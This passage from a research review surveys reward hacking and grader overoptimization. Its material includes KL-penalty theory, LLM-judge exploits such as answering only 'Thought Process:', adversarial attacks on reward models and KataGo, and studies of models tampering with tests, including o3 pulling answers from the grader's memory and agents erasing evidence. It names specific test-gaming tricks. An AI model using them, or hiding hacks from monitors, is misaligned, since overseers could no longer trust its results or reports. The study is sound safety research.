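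With a heavy-tailed score, some policies provably achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. A policy can add about one point to its average score by producing an error of at least 1,000 once in a thousand answers, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. It can gain as much by producing an error of at least a million once in a million answers, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003. The divergence keeps shrinking as the errors get larger and rarer. If the chance were e^(−x) instead, the first policy's KL divergence would be about 1, and making the errors larger and rarer wouldn't reduce it.

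When the true value is light-tailed, a policy that exploits such errors under a severe enough penalty can have an enormous score yet be no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The tilting formula also fails here. Its total Z is infinite for any β, so no best policy exists.

If the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, the result reverses. As the penalty weight shrinks, the true value of the best policy grows without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but selecting for ever higher scores still brings the average true value back to zero. The grader is accurate about very good outputs and erratic about mediocre ones, so the highest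 scores go to mediocre outputs that it happens to overrate.

Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found that they looked mostly light-tailed. They believe that reward errors in practice aren't independent of true value, and suggest that this may explain the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

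The catastrophic result doesn't apply to graders whose scores have an upper limit, such as the pass-or-fail graders common in programming tasks, but ordinary exploitation can still occur. In the good-answer example, scores never exceed 2, but a penalty of weight 0.05 would still lead to a policy that uses the exploit more than 99.9% of the time.

### Errors that training ignores

The results of Skalse et al., Karwowski et al. and Kwa et al. mostly concern which policies exist or which are best. Shang et al. instead follow the plain gradient through training and sort the grader's errors by their effect. Their mathematical results assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose logits depend linearly on fixed features.

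A reward error is generally benign if it gives a bad output a score below the policy's starting average, because training still makes that output less likely. It can also be benign if the output is very unlikely at the start. An error is beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre output that would otherwise have delayed the policy in reaching the best one. An error is harmful if it scores a bad output above the best one. It is also harmful if it gives a middling score to a bad output that is likelier than the best one at the start, since the policy may then get stuck on the bad output.

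The claim about unlikely outputs is the most relevant to Turner's view, and it holds even though the exact gradient takes every output into account. Shang and colleagues compare training on the flawed grader with training on a perfect one, and prove that the two policies stay close if the misjudged outputs start out rare enough. But the longer the training, the rarer those outputs must be, and the requirement tightens exponentially. If outputs have features of length one and the error is as large as possible, the bound for a one-in-a-million exploit guarantees that the policies stay within one percentage point of each other only until η · t reaches about 0.9. In the good-answer example, the plain gradient leaves the exploit rare for vastly longer than that, so the bound is very loose there. It doesn't guarantee that the policies stay close in long runs where outputs share features.

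Shang and colleagues also tested the classification on real reward models. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by counting how often it prefers the best of several answers. Ignoring mistakes about answers that scored below the policy's average usually made this measure better at predicting the results of training, though the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to mistakes about improbable answers didn't consistently help. At least in these measurements, then, developers can't determine which of a reward model's mistakes they can ignore just from whether an answer is improbable at the start.

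## Experiments that set search and training against a fixed grader

Developers don't know how often a real language model would write each exploit, so they can't calculate how much a grader's errors will hurt the model. They have to optimize against the grader and measure the result. Researchers have done this with best-of-n, ordinary training, and training designed to find the grader's errors.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same reward models

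*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the best-known comparison of the two methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed true quality ratings for a huge number of answers, and collecting them from people would have cost too much. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model's scores determined which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, then optimized against each one with best-of-n (search) and PPO (training). Finally, they scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

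With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the grader's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. α reflects how quickly quality improves early, and β reflects how much the grader's errors reduce it later. Larger graders had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

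The formulas also imply that the gold score returns to its starting value when d reaches twice its peak value for best-of-n, and e times (about 2.7 times) its peak value for reinforcement learning. These multiples are similar, but d grows much more slowly with the number of samples than with the number of training steps. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaks at a divergence of 4, with n around 150, it returns to its starting value at a divergence of 16, with n around 24 million. PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who trained for about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps would therefore lose everything that training had gained. These figures extrapolate the fitted curves, but they suggest that it is much easier to train for too long than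 to draw too many samples.

Reinforcement learning looks weaker than search when measured by KL divergence, because it needed much more divergence both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Gao and colleagues warn against this comparison. Some changes to a policy, such as switching between synonyms, add to the divergence without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect and add almost no divergence. When they compared the methods at equal grader scores, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the grader's score and the gold score, but it reached a higher gold score before the decline.

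So both methods favoured the grader's errors, and which one looked stronger depended on the measure. We can infer less about which errors each method can reach, because the curves average over all answers. Any error that the gold model shared with a grader also counted as quality. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models could actively manipulate a grader, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

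"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy as one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy had been expected to overoptimize sooner. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, but the paper suggests that this result may depend on the training settings.

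Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers divided training into k equal stretches and retrained the grader on fresh data for each one. If α and β stay the same throughout, the gold score at a given total distance d rises by β · d · log k, and its peak is k times as far away and k times as high. The gain can't keep growing with k forever, because the formula fails for very short stretches, but the result supports Shah's view that developers should improve the grader during training.

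### Later tests of the curves

Quality also rises and then falls in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when GPT-4 judged quality. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these results don't distinguish the two curves.

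*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the grader. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped but had no clean formula for the effect. The new experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and graders with 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied M from 600 to 300,000 and ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log M.

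They explain this with a simple model. Suppose the true values of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of those 2M. The average maximum of N draws from a bell curve is at most σ times the square root of 2 log N. A separate argument shows that a policy with KL divergence K can't gain more than σ times the square root of 2K. Together these give:

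gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the limit set by the data by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, this limit applies, and a larger divergence doesn't raise it.

For the smallest grader, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The experiment therefore barely distinguishes the two slow-growing formulas for that grader. For the larger graders, the square root of log M fit significantly better.

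Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with a stand-in for reinforcement learning, which used the tilting formula to reweight the same 8,192 answers to each prompt. Reweighting can't produce new answers, so it leaves out the gradual steps by which training can reach rarer exploits. They leave real policy training to future work. Their theory also treats the comparisons as at worst noisy, and its proof rules out a grader that uses them well but still leads the policy to disaster.

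Best-of-n and training also depend on different properties of a grader. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one. The update formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose a grader scores a bad, a middling and an excellent answer 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Best-of-n uses only the order, which is correct, but training barely changes the policy because all three scores are almost equal to the baseline. A grader that scored the same answers 0.1, 0 and 1 would rank the first two incorrectly but move the policy towards the excellent answer much faster.

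### Reward hacking without training

Best-of-n can cause reward hacking too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for overoptimization that sets in once n passes a certain point. It proves that for best-of-n and several related methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

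This theorem shows that if quality starts to fall after rising, it won't recover, so a developer can look for a single best value of n. Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem doesn't show that it will happen with any particular grader. Their algorithm for finding the best n needs true scores for a sample of outputs, so the developer must have a better source of judgement than the grader.

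The earlier example with good answers, poor answers and a one-in-a-million exploit shows how slowly best-of-n can get worse as n grows. It does best at n of about 110, where it returns a good answer 99.99% of the time. That rate is still 99.9% at n = 1,000 and about 90% at n = 100,000. The exploit doesn't win half the time until n reaches around 700,000. Exact natural-gradient training on the same example never got above about 98% good answers.

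The gap would be much wider if the exploit scored 100 instead of 2. Best-of-n would behave as before, because it only uses the order of the scores. Under the exact natural gradient, the exploit would catch up with the good answers when η · t reached about 0.12, and the share of good answers would never reach 11%. So the size of a grader's largest mistakes can increase the pressure from training, but not from best-of-n.

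Khalaf and colleagues also show that the two methods can nearly match once the sizes of the scores no longer matter. They replace each score with its rank, so that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and set the number of samples each time to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. This gives almost the same policy as the tilting formula. When the two policies have the same average score, their KL divergences differ by less than 0.01. Since ideal training and a form of best-of-n can be this similar, the extra divergence that Gao and colleagues saw with PPO probably came from how PPO works in practice.

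Reward hacking can appear with only a few hundred samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models by running best-of-n with n up to 405 on 1,000 prompts. The standard reward model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but a separate gold model rated those answers lowest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes reducing reward hacking in best-of-n with pessimism, which protected offline learning from wrong rewards.

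### The judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

The reward models in these experiments mostly made moderate errors, and quality declined gradually. A training run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went wrong much more dramatically. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions. The grader was a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It read the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, then replied yes if the response matched the correct answer and no if it didn't. A yes earned a reward of 1 and a no earned 0.

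The run used 120,000 responses, four to each of 30,000 questions. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

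The policy came across this input, which looks like one only an attacker would find, while training on questions and answers. Nobody had told it to look for the judge's errors. The exploit was closer to ordinary output than it looks, because language models often begin a solution with a phrase like "Thought process:" and the policy had only to stop there. That probably made the exploit far more common at the start of training than the bizarre token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by attacking a reward model's internals, though Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the starting model gave such responses.

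The policy couldn't answer every question correctly, but the same short phrase passed on about nine questions in ten. Suppose the policy chooses between two strategies, honest attempts that pass half the time and the phrase, which passes 90% of the time. Their average scores differ by 0.4, so exact natural-gradient training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e each time η · t rises by 2.5. Because the phrase works on nearly any question, its success on one question also makes the policy more likely to use it on others, which wouldn't happen with an exploit that depended on the details of a single question.

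Zhao and colleagues went on to test other judges with ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. They used questions from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to general reasoning. The table gives the share of these responses that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and collection |
|---|---|---|
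| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen family, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty responses than those with 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. In support of this, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 88% of the empty responses to the school arithmetic questions when it could see the question, and none when it couldn't. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts raised the 88% to 96%.

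Zhao and colleagues built the repaired judge by cutting off 20,000 solutions after the first sentence, labelling the fragments as wrong and adding them to the judge's training data. The repair worked even on near-empty responses that weren't in that data, and the judge agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did. But these tests used a fixed list of responses, and a new policy trained against the repaired judge might find a response outside that list that still fools it.

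### Training a policy to find a reward model's errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies specifically to find errors in a target reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the policy with the target's score minus 8 to 12 times the score from a second reward model. An answer earns this reward only if the target scores it above the average for the starting model's answers to that prompt, and all other answers get a lower reward. The policy therefore does best with answers that the target overrates and the second model scores very low.

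For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy in the ordinary way, on the target's score alone. They ran this training for 240 steps, three times as long as gave the best results, so that it would overoptimize. An attack counted as a success if the target scored an answer above another that human annotators considered better. The annotators judged 50 pairs for each method:

| Target reward model | Ordinary training, run too long | Adv-RM |
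|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of the three reward models it targeted. The first gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. In a related experiment with a gold model, the policy trained the ordinary way often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

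Bukharin and colleagues trained an adversarial policy and an ordinary one with a policy gradient, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Each took about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. The important difference was the reward. Policy-gradient training can therefore find gibberish that a leading reward model overrates, using only scores, but training on that model's score alone mostly led to other outputs. This is good evidence for Turner's claim that it matters whether something is looking for the grader's errors. Critics can reply that ordinary training was moving in the same direction and ran for only 240 steps.

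The adversarial policy also had a training signal that an ordinary policy lacks, because the second model's low scores indicated which of the policy's high-scoring answers were probably bad. This signal had to be strong for the method to work well. In the gold-model experiment, Adv-RM succeeded 93% of the time by a strict standard. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced this to 16%, and dropping the requirement that the target's score be above average reduced it to zero.

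Errors that an adversary finds can still matter for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the adversarial answers with better ones, added the pairs to the target reward model's training data, and trained a new reward model. Ordinary policies could then train against the new model for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Part of this benefit may come from adding clearly bad examples of any kind, since a rival method that adds answers to unrelated prompts also helped, though less.

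Disagreement between two reward models can expose extreme exploits, but it is little use against the mild ones that ordinary training tends to find. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 on adversarial answers but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Adv-RM also misses any error that both reward models share.

### Adversarial policies in Go

Go is a good place to look for rare exploits because its rules determine the winner and the best programs play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained policies to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo contains a neural network that estimates its chance of winning from any position. This network is the fixed grader, and an adversary benefits when its estimates are wrong. The adversary's own reward signal has no such errors because it is based on the actual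 result of the game.

The adversaries combined training with search. Each learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and before each move it explored about 600 continuations, using KataGo's network to predict the replies. It had no access to the network's parameters or gradients.

The first adversary took about 92,000 games to train and beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

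They trained another adversary against the repaired program. Training took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary found a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. But the adversary doesn't play Go well in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

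KataGo had played about 57 million games against itself in training. Self-play also favours whatever beats the current opponent, so any version that captured such a ring would have been rewarded for winning. Yet KataGo never learned to use this trick or defend against it, whereas the adversary found it in under 2% as many games. One reason may be that KataGo's opponent kept changing as KataGo improved, while the adversary played against copies that didn't learn from their losses. The adversary also started from random parameters, which the researchers chose partly to encourage exploration, and faced weak early versions of KataGo before strong ones.

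The adversary's success didn't depend on deep search, since exploring more than 600 continuations per move gave it no further advantage. The exploit doesn't rely on a special sequence of moves either, and it is simple enough for a person to use. A Go expert on the research team learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. People had used KataGo for years without finding the flaw before training exposed it.

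Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other systems. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Gleave and others, who trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that were less capable than people. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

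### Defences against known attacks and new ones

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on such positions for much longer. They also tried nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other, and they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained adversaries against each result:

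| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row found a new attack that gets KataGo to needlessly give away two stones. The others used variants of the ring attack. People see little difference between these variants, but a program that had learned to resist one often lost to the next.

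The defences did make attacks harder. Training the adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, but that adversary won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding a new attack. They think a program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks.

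One failed attack doesn't show that a grader is safe, because a training run can miss an exploit that another run finds against the same target. Bukharin and colleagues stopped repairing their reward models after two rounds, when Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. In the nine-round Go experiment, three of the intermediate defenders also seemed fairly robust, because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. But the final adversary beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. An argmax search over all strategies would have found each defender's weakness.

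## Reward hacking in the training of language models

The Go adversaries began with random parameters and learned the game by playing it. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large part of the internet, including many accounts of how programmers cheat on tests, so it may already have learned about an exploit that it almost never uses. Reinforcement learning can make that exploit common only if the model tries it on a training task. To judge how far this training goes in finding exploits, we need to know which exploits the model had already learned about and how often it used them before, as well as how often it used them afterwards.

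### Three ways of learning about the same hacks

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from the company's real training runs, where a model could pass by tampering with the tests. The models learned about the hacks either from a description in the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents. Training on the documents alone didn't make the models misbehave, but models that learned to hack then misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment.

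Anthropic's models and training software are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). The tasks were competition programming problems, hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The grader ran tests on each program and rewarded it for passing. A program could get the reward without solving the problem by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or by altering the test report.

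| Where the models learned of the hacks | Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) | GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack, the larger model less consistently |
| Documents read before training | Learned to hack | Didn't learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The loopholes and the reward for using them were the same throughout, but the models differed in how likely they were to try them. The documents taught the models about the hacks. When the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking, models that had read the documents mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, unless the prompt encouraged hacking, the models that had read the documents hardly ever used the hacks and the original models never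 did. Even the Olmo models learned to hack from the documents only after the researchers changed the training settings to encourage exploration, for example by drawing more samples for each problem.

Turner's argument about exploration predicts this result, although the two families of models also differ in other ways. The researchers took the Olmo models from an early stage of development, whereas OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models for release.

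The first row of the table supports Shah. The prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this. Models learned to hack under most of the penalties the researchers tried, though they generally learned sooner when the penalty was lower.

A higher penalty may have had the side effect of making the models' reasoning misleading. In a few pairs of runs that differed only in the penalty, models trained with the higher penalty more often wrote about solving the problem honestly in their reasoning and then submitted a hack. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed these hacks. Golechha and colleagues haven't repeated the comparison enough times to be sure that the penalty was the cause.

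### What followed from learning to hack

The open models hacked consistently, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had read the documents gave misaligned answers 12.8% of the time, averaged over several evaluations. Most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. A comparison model trained in the same way, but with the loopholes closed, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. Among the models that learned only from documents, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the clearest increase over its comparison.

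Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result. So part of the later misbehaviour in those models may come from the documents, not from the hacking that reinforcement learning rewarded.

Anthropic's study also tested inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The idea is that a model which repeatedly does something it regards as wrong may come to see itself as a bad model, and permission might prevent this. The open-model experiment tried six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest with the prompt that requested hacking.

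Permission to hack therefore did not stop the grader from rewarding the hack. Its effect on other behaviour was less clear than in Anthropic's study, and on two evaluations the models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved the most. Each version was trained only once, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

### Training on documents about hacking

An earlier experiment at Anthropic shows that the documents a model is trained on can change its starting rate of reward hacking. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training several Claude models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set described Claude as driven to maximize reward and prone to hacking, and the other described it as always following the user's intent. Neither set contained examples of hacking.

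The researchers then gave the models office-style tasks with an incentive to cut corners, and another model judged whether they had done so. In the largest model, the documents that described hacking raised the rate of corner-cutting from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the other set lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a smaller model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2% and the other lowered it to 2.9%. The documents gave the models no practice at hacking and no reward for it, so the change came only from the descriptions of Claude's behavior.

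Blatant cheating was much rarer. Hu and colleagues gave Haiku simple Python problems and the grading code, which had a flaw that let a submission overwrite the test. After brief training that rewarded only correct formatting, the original Haiku attempted this in 0.02% of cases. The version trained on text about hacking attempted it in 0.09% of cases and was the only version to succeed, in 0.03%.

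Those numbers are tiny, but they matter if reinforcement learning follows. In the earlier example run of 51,200 samples, a success rate of 0.03% would produce about 15 successful hacks for the grader to reward, even if the rate never rose.

Later, more realistic training, using either example conversations or a reward for being helpful, honest and harmless, brought test overwriting back to about zero, though milder effects sometimes survived. Hu and colleagues also trained models on examples of helpful behaviour, after which the models rarely reasoned about reward, and then used reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All the models hacked more than before, but those trained on text about a reward-driven Claude reasoned about reward much more often. Later rewards may therefore easily bring back a tendency that earlier training has hidden.

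### When the model rarely tries the hack

The AI research group EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models to hack. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed grader. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular string as a comment. A harder one was to write a program that changed the inputs the grader used to work out the right answers. Each problem description included hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

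The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems and varied the training in many ways. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, a measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that measure overstated the hacking, because it included genuine attempts whose bugs the flawed graders had missed.

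The researchers next trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen under 5%. The two models were about equally able to find unfamiliar exploits, but only GPT-OSS had acquired a general tendency to use them. That tendency affects how many exploits a reward signal can reinforce, and nobody could predict it from the grader or the update formula.

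### Persuading human raters

All the graders so far in this section were programs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test whether ordinary training also produces exploits of human judgement. It used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The graders for this task were a reward model trained for it and a general reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a model wrote a program and got a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this grader because people who checked the programs in a pilot study usually wrote only a few simple tests.

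After training, they asked people to judge the models' outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct:

| Task and grader used in training | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
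| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People also approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The models already invented evidence before training, but their inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and training made the inventions more convincing. The trained programming model also wrote incorrect programs that passed tests the human judges had just made up, so the exploit worked on tests that were not used in training.

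These results are much weaker evidence than they first appeared. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

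Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the full passages. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. The earlier arithmetic about exploits and good answers suggests why. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by exploiting the reward model with persuasive answers.

But when Fluri and colleagues kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as it had in the original setup. This suggests that the older model or its prompt also contributed to the original hacking, which they attribute entirely to the missing text. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problems. The original paper may still be right that training can mislead human raters, but its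 numbers shouldn't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Hacking by released models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, sees models only after their developers have trained them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The tasks came from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections that cover software and AI research, and programs graded the results. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 instead wrote code that searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the system had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that would have let the system time it properly.

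METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, including every run on one task, eventually. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also be harder. The true rates could be higher than these, because when METR checked its two detection methods on an older model, they agreed on two hacks but each missed at least one the other caught.

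The model seemed able to identify its own cheating. After it planned the graphics-processor hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and the model answered no every time. Telling it to solve a task in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to hack in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as real scientific work with consequences for people. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who tried its tasks, even though they could earn more money for higher scores.

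METR's evaluations gave o3 no reward, so it must already have tended to cheat before them. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat when it was trained on similar tasks, which is plausible, but METR doesn't know how often o3 cheated before that training. METR also warns that punishing only the hacking a monitor detects may teach models to hack in ways that are harder to detect.

By 2026 developers were publishing hack rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on tasks that have no honest solution:

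| Task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Don't hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Don't hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

We can't compare these rates with o3's, because hacking is the only way to pass an impossible task. But they show that an instruction not to hack can matter a lot for one model and fail with another. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the computer-screen tasks after being told not to.

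Evaluators outside the companies have kept finding such cases. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts two from a METR report of May 2026. An Anthropic agent used a loophole after its programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase evidence of how it reached its conclusion. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are much less aligned in everyday use than their system cards suggest, though this is one user's impression.

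In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It added a test built around a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and said that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or amplify them?

None of these reports covers how rare an exploit can be at the start of training and still become common. Researchers have studied a similar question about honest problem-solving, which is whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) couldn't, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve sometimes.

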